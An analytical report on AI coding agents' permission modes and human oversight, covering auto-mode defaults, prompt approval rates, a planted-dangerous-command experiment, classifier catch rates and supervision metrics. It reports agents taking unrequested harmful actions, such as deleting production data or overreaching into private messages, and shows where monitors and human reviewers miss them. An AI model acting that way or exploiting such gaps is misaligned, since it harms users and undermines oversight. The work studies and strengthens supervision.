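Even a perfect estimate of the effect would not show why people stayed in the new mode. Some may never have thought about it, while others may have tried it and preferred it. In the invented comparison, 72% of subscribers worked mainly in auto mode in September. About 44 of those 72 percentage points came from people who would otherwise have been in manual mode. Another 24 points came from people who would have been in auto mode without the change, based on the comparison group's trend, and a net 4 points came from bypass mode.

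That leaves 56% of users whose mode doesn't seem to have followed the default. Half of them (28 points) were in auto mode, and the rest were in bypass mode (20 points) or manual mode (8 points). Auto mode would then be the most popular choice among people who chose for themselves, but with far less support than 72% suggests. We don't know what the other 44% prefer. They may strongly prefer auto mode but have discovered this only because the default changed.

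Users leaving bypass mode is better evidence of agreement than users leaving manual mode. People who started every session in bypass mode, through a launch flag or a saved setting, stayed in it in August unless they stopped using the flag, changed the setting, accepted the one-time offer or switched during a session. A fall in bypass mode use could therefore show that people had come to think auto mode was good enough, though dropping the flag takes little thought and some may have done it only because they saw the announcement.

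Answers to the one-time offer would also help. Everyone who saw it had already saved another mode and had to accept or decline, so no one moved to auto mode by doing nothing. The results would not apply to users in general, because most people probably never save a starting mode. They should also be reported separately for users who had saved manual mode and users who had saved bypass mode, because accepting the offer loosens the setting for the first group and tightens it for the second.

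In a terminal, a user can switch from auto mode back to manual mode with one press of Shift+Tab, while the reverse takes at least three. But the switch lasts only until the session ends, and keeping manual mode permanently means saving it in a settings file. In the VS Code extension, a switch to manual mode carries over to later conversations. If many more people returned to manual mode in VS Code than in the terminal, that would hint that effort kept some terminal users in auto mode, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

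An employer could run a stronger test with managed settings. It would start terminal sessions in manual mode for a random half of its teams and in auto mode for the rest, let everyone switch, and swap the defaults after two months. Both halves would have the same models, prices and news at any given time. The swap would give people in the first auto-mode group experience of both modes. Those who then switched back to auto mode would have shown that they prefer it, while those who stayed in manual mode would have either followed the default both times or changed their minds.

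Asking people to choose a mode removes the default. At first launch, a random group of new users could see descriptions of manual mode and auto mode, in random order, with neither preselected. Comparing their choices with the modes used by new users who start with the default would show how much the default influences which mode people use. The descriptions would need neutral wording, because if one option were called safer, the comparison would also include the effect of that claim.

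### What retention figures exist

A search found no published figure for how many people stayed in auto mode after the switch, went back to manual mode or moved on to bypass mode. Neither the August announcement nor its October update contains one. Anthropic also hasn't published the share of users who chose auto mode while it was still optional, so outsiders have no baseline.

The closest available statement is about Anthropic's own staff. At a conference in July, two Anthropic employees told Willison that "almost every single person" at the company used auto mode. This is weak evidence of what customers would choose, because auto mode is the default for Claude Code inside Anthropic and employees have an obvious reason to use a feature their colleagues built.

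A useful retention figure would cover everyone whose starting mode changed on 14 August, including those who later stopped using Claude Code. It would give the share in each mode after a fixed time, such as eight weeks, and the share who had quit. If the change affected 1,000 people, 100 quit and 810 of the other 900 stayed in auto mode, retention would be 90% among active users but 81% among everyone affected. The 90% figure would exclude people who quit because they disliked the new mode.

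The share of users who keep a new default should be compared with the choices of similar users who still have the old one. Suppose 90% of users stay in auto mode when it is the default. If 90% of the comparison group stay in manual mode, most people are keeping whichever mode they are given. If half of the comparison group switch to auto mode on their own, many of the users who stayed in auto mode probably wanted it.

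## Whether the setting shows how closely people supervise

A strict default ensures that permission prompts appear, but users may not read them. A developer in manual mode may accept every prompt within a second, while one in bypass mode may watch the agent's output and stop it when something looks wrong. The share of users in each mode therefore measures supervision well only if people in manual mode review what they approve.

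### What a 97% approval rate shows

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, Anthropic's figure was 97%. Giri and Raina found a rate of 97.1% in the week of sessions they studied in Kiro's command-line tool.

If Anthropic calculated both figures the same way, refusals fell from 7% to 3% of prompts in five months. People may have become less attentive, but better models would also propose fewer commands worth refusing. The group of people answering prompts also changed as auto mode became available on more plans.

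Anthropic considers 97% high enough to suggest that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, the approval rate reveals very little. Let $\pi$ be the share of prompts that are dangerous, $c$ the share of dangerous prompts that a reviewer refuses, and $f$ the share of harmless prompts that the reviewer refuses. Then

$$\text{approval rate}=1-\pi c-(1-\pi)f$$

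The table applies this to four imaginary reviewers who each see 1,000 prompts, 10 of them dangerous.

| Reviewer | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 10 | 0 | 99% |
| Never looks | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Catches every danger, and refuses 20 harmless commands for other reasons | 10 | 20 | 97% |
| Refuses 30 prompts at random | 0.3 on average | 29.7 on average | 97% |

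The last two reviewers have the same approval rate, although one catches everything and the other almost nothing.

OpenAI's reviewing model, Auto-review, is a real example of a high approval rate combined with a high catch rate. According to Trębacz and colleagues, it approved 99.1% of the requests it received in OpenAI's internal traffic, which is higher than the approval rate of Claude Code's users. In a separate test, it denied 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, such as unrequested data transfers and irreversible operations.

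Anthropic also compares permission prompts with plans, the proposals that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, so they don't approve everything the product shows them. The gap doesn't measure how carefully they read prompts, though, because a plan can be safe and still not be what the user wanted, whereas users seldom have a reason to reject a request to run a project's tests.

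### An experiment with planted commands

To measure the catch rate directly, researchers need to know which prompts are dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, but nothing dangerous ever ran.

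The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that testers refused.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
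| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught only six (about 5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Using both checks together would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who answers prompts the way these testers did would add very little protection beyond the classifier.

Testers refused about 17% of the planted dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic describes this as people doing worse as sessions got longer. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the two percentages come from different people. People who approve everything quickly may also get through more prompts, so some of the testers who reached 50 may have been careless from the start. Placing the command at random wouldn't fix this if some testers stopped before reaching it. Fatigue could plausibly explain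 the drop, but the published results don't separate its effect from differences between testers.

The 13.6% average could mean that every tester paid attention about one time in seven, or that about one tester in seven read every prompt while the others read none. Each tester got only one planted command, so the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

### How far the result applies to real work

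Developers have more to lose than the testers did, because a dangerous command could delete their own database. A tester may reasonably assume that nothing in an artificial project matters. Developers also know their own projects, which helps them notice a command that doesn't belong. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, while an agent's real mistakes can be much harder to recognise.

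Anthropic doesn't list the commands or report how often testers refused harmless prompts. A catch rate is incomplete without that refusal rate, because a reviewer who refuses everything catches every danger. In March, Anthropic published a false-alarm rate for the classifier, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees.

The experiment may also overstate how well the classifier works. In March, Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. This mistake is probably less common when researchers insert a command into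 an unrelated session. But with only 52 cases, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 70% to 91%, so the two results are compatible.

Some of those 52 cases are in the test set because an employee refused the action, so some people do review carefully. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who check every action closely. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

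Anthropic published the experiment in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome, and a search found no independent replication. But the gap is so large that even if real developers were four times as attentive as the testers, they would still catch only about 54% of such commands.

The result also suggests that the share of dangerous commands stopped can vary more between two people in manual mode than between two modes. Suppose an agent attempts 100 dangerous commands that would each trigger a prompt. Someone who reviews like the average tester stops about 14, while a careful colleague might stop 90. The classifier stops about 89 at the rate in the experiment. Counting users by permission mode would group the two colleagues together and put the classifier's user in a looser category.

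### Harmful actions in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. It started with sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model then scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 means damage such as deleting rows from a production database.

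Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so how the modes compare overall depends on how often the pipeline flags each one. If each mode had 100,000 sessions and the pipeline flagged 1,000 of the manual ones, 63 of those 1,000 (6.3%) would contain serious unrequested harm. The table shows how the comparison changes with the number of flagged auto-mode sessions.

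| Flagged auto-mode sessions | With serious harm, at 2.4% | Compared with 63 in manual mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | Far fewer |
| 2,000 | 48 | Fewer |
| 3,000 | 72 | More |

Auto mode's advantage would disappear if the pipeline flagged auto-mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual sessions. This could happen if, for example, the pipeline flagged sessions for attempts that the classifier had blocked. Anthropic hasn't published the flagging rates. If the pipeline flagged manual sessions more often, auto mode's true advantage would be larger than the figures show.

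Users also chose their mode, because auto mode was optional in May and June. They may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, as Anthropic advises for production systems, which would make manual mode look worse than it is. Auto-mode sessions may have run longer, with more opportunities for something to go wrong, which would make auto mode look worse.

Even a reliable difference between the modes wouldn't show that people had approved the harmful actions. Many Claude Code users have allow-rules that let almost any command run without a prompt in manual mode. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the harmful actions triggered a prompt, so some may have run without anyone being asked. The experiment is better evidence about people's attention than the production data, which are more useful for showing that serious unrequested harm occurs in manual mode at all.

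### Choosing to be asked

People who choose a stricter setting don't necessarily use it to refuse more. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an imaginary assistant through a day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking a ride to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the tasks required.

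One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overreached. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| Design | Participants | Overreaching actions blocked | Approval rate when prompted about one |
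|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 60% | 40% |
| Automated review, with referrals | 44 | 54% | 46% |
| Self-written rules | 35 | 40% | 67% |

After adjusting for the specific actions and their order, rules that users wrote themselves blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of every action, and 14.5 points less than automated review. Only the difference from approval of every action remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

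The third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions until the assistant was already working. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 by hand, and "allow" rules let through the other 15. Before the simulation, participants had said how they wanted the assistant to handle some of the same actions. In 56 cases, someone who had answered "never" later got a prompt for that action under an "ask" rule, and in 24 of those cases they approved it. Participants in all three groups felt about equally in control, so asking users whether they feel in control wouldn't have revealed the difference.

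The study can't show why people with "ask" rules approved more. They saw prompts only for categories they hadn't already allowed or forbidden, and the three designs differed in several ways. Yan also recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment. The result was similar among participants who were randomly assigned. The participants weren't developers, and nothing they approved had real consequences.

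Overreach in this study was not always dangerous. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the first group approved, perhaps because they welcomed the help. Excluding that call raises the share of overreach the first group blocked from 60% to 68%.

Both figures are several times higher than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. Yan's participants had only 18 decisions to make, more than a third of them about actions that overreached, and every prompt described the action in plain language. Anthropic's testers could see dozens of technical prompts with one dangerous command among them. The studies differ in too many other ways for a direct comparison, but they suggest people refuse more when prompts are few, readable and often worth refusing. If so, a setting that removes routine prompts could lead people to review the remaining ones more closely.

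### Supervision outside permission prompts

A log of permission modes doesn't record whether users supervise by interrupting the agent. In its February study, Anthropic divided Claude Code's work into turns, each lasting from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. People with around 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted around 9%. The more experienced users also approved actions automatically more often, so Anthropic concludes that they had moved from checking each step to stepping in when necessary.

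Part of this rise could have other causes. A user in manual mode can stop an unwanted command by refusing the prompt, while a user without prompts has to interrupt, so the same objection counts as a refusal in one case and an interruption in the other. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. As with auto-approval, the heaviest users may have interrupted more often from the start.

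Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 interruptions. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or excessive (17%). Other users interrupted because they had enough help to continue alone or wanted to take the next step themselves (7% each). These reasons show that people were following the work. They are weaker evidence that people would notice a dangerous command, and even if they did, a deletion can finish before anyone has time to react.

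Fewer interventions don't necessarily mean less supervision either, because a better agent gives people fewer reasons to step in. Among Anthropic staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

The agent can also bring a person back into the work by asking a question. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. In 35% of the cases where it stopped itself, it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation before acting. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which gave many users a chance to look at the work within a minute, whatever their permission mode.

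Public session records show people objecting to results as well as to actions. In *SWE-chat*, which probably includes little company code, 45.7% of the analysed Claude Code prompt turns drew corrections, rejections or reports of failure, or 50.2% counting interruptions. Only 59.4% of the code that agents produced ended up in commits, although agents may have rewritten some of the rest themselves.

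Some teams choose to supervise agents at the end of a task. Adobe's merchandising platform team runs its agents in auto mode and has engineers review the finished pull requests, according to Anthropic's August announcement. Claude Code's classifier similarly lets edits inside the project through without review because people can inspect and reverse them with version control.

Reviewing an agent's code doesn't reveal everything the agent did to produce it. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) points out that a command that uploads a password or deletes a file elsewhere on the computer may leave no trace in the finished code. In the paper's survey of 203 developers, 61% of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review.

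It is also hard for an outsider to tell whether anyone reviewed the finished work. In some of the Copilot pull requests where Nadi found no human intervention, someone may have read the changes carefully and merged them because nothing was wrong.

People who do read the work may still adopt the agent's judgement. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial in which 50 specialists in causal inference analysed data with a coding agent and recommended a policy. Several decisions had two defensible answers, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour for each. On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's side 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The trial shows that a person can make the final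 decision without having much independent influence on it, though not that participants missed errors, since neither answer was wrong.

### Human involvement in agents built by customers

In Anthropic's February study, overall 73% of customers' tool calls appeared to involve a person, but the share varied with task complexity. It was 87% for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for the most complex, such as writing a compiler.

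Anthropic offers two explanations for this difference. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and experienced users, who give agents more freedom, may be more likely to assign complex tasks. People may therefore supervise least closely on the tasks where the agent makes the most decisions.

"Involved" is a much weaker condition than "approved the action". These estimates are an upper bound because they include false detections, which can occur when a conversation contains a person's message, such as a comment the agent is moderating. The bound covers only involvement visible in the tool call and its context, not later review by the customer.

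The average may also hide the cases that matter most. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, which would be about 8,000 of the 998,481 calls in the sample. The main text doesn't give the share of those that involved a person, which would be more useful for judging risk than the 73%.

### How many actions people stop

Approval rates describe prompts, but most tool calls never trigger one. Multiplying the prompt rate by the refusal rate gives the share of all calls that people stop at a prompt. For Kiro, this is

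$$15.8\%\times 2.9\%\approx 0.46\%$$

or about one call in 220. Those refusals include commands that were merely unnecessary, so the share of calls in which someone prevented harm must be smaller. Anthropic's August announcement doesn't include a prompt rate, so readers can't do the same calculation for Claude Code.

In one week of Amazon's internal use of "Approve for me", about 30% of actions went to the reviewing model, which referred about 2% of those to the user and blocked under 1%. That means the model referred about 0.6% of all actions to the user and blocked under 0.3%. The total share that reached a person was probably at least 0.6%, because permission rules handled the other 70% of actions and some of those rules may have required Kiro to ask.

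| Product and setting | Reached a person | A person refused | A model blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiro's command-line tool, one week of interactive sessions | 15.8% of tool calls | 0.46% | None |
| "Approve for me" inside Amazon, one week | At least about 0.6% of actions | Not published | Under 0.3% |
| Codex inside OpenAI, if users had approved by hand | 7.2% of actions | Not published | None |
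| Codex inside OpenAI, with Auto-review | 0.03% of actions | Not published | 0.07% |

The Codex rows come from the illustration by Trębacz and colleagues. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of Auto-review's seven denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

The newer modes in the table have certainly reduced the number of decisions people make, but people could still prevent as much harm if they catch a larger share of dangerous commands when a model refers only a few doubtful ones to them than when they see hundreds of prompts. Testing this would require data on how often people refuse the actions that a reviewing model refers to them, which none of the vendors has published.

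Refusals by people and by models also aren't interchangeable. If OpenAI's staff had refused prompts at Kiro's rate, they would have stopped about 21 of the 720 actions instead of seven. Some of the extra refusals might have caught real problems, while others might have reflected personal preference.

### Measures to report beside the mode share

Five more measures would show most of what the permission mode leaves out. The table applies them to two invented teams that each make 80% of their tool calls in manual mode.

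| Measure | Calculation | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt rate | Permission prompts ÷ tool calls | 15% | 15% |
| Refusals | Refused prompts ÷ tool calls | 0.45% | 0.45% |
| Interruptions | Turns that a user interrupted ÷ all turns | 9% | 3% |
| Catch rate | Planted dangerous commands refused ÷ planted dangerous commands | 60% | 10% |
| Review after the fact | Merged agent changes that a person reviewed first ÷ merged agent changes | 95% | 40% |

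The teams have the same mode share, prompt rate and refusals, so these measures alone would suggest that they supervise their agents equally well. But Team B misses nine in ten planted commands and merges most of its agents' changes without review.

Each measure needs context. The prompt rate depends on the sandbox as well as the user's choices. Sampling the reasons for interruptions would separate corrections from impatience. Recorded reviews of finished work have the same weakness as permission prompts, because someone can approve a pull request without reading it. Teams that use a classifier-reviewed mode should also report how many actions the model blocks, how many it refers to a person, and how often the person overrules it. OpenAI already monitors approvals, rejections and user overrides for Auto-review, according to Trębacz and colleagues.

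The catch rate is the most informative of the five and the hardest to obtain. An employer could run the test in a disposable container, using a project whose tools lead the agent to propose a command that looks destructive but does nothing. The test should also include some harmless but unusual commands, to measure false alarms. Staff should know that these tests happen, but not when, and their results should not be used in performance reviews.

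If the true rate is near 14%, testing about 185 people with one planted command each would give a margin of error of 5 percentage points. Giving each person two, at random points in different sessions, would also show whether a few people always review carefully or everyone does so occasionally. If one person in seven catches every planted command and the others catch none, about 14% will catch both. If everyone has a one-in-seven chance of catching each command, only about 2% will catch both. The employer could ask consistently careful reviewers to handle the riskiest work, but if everyone is careful only occasionally, reducing the number of routine prompts would probably help more.
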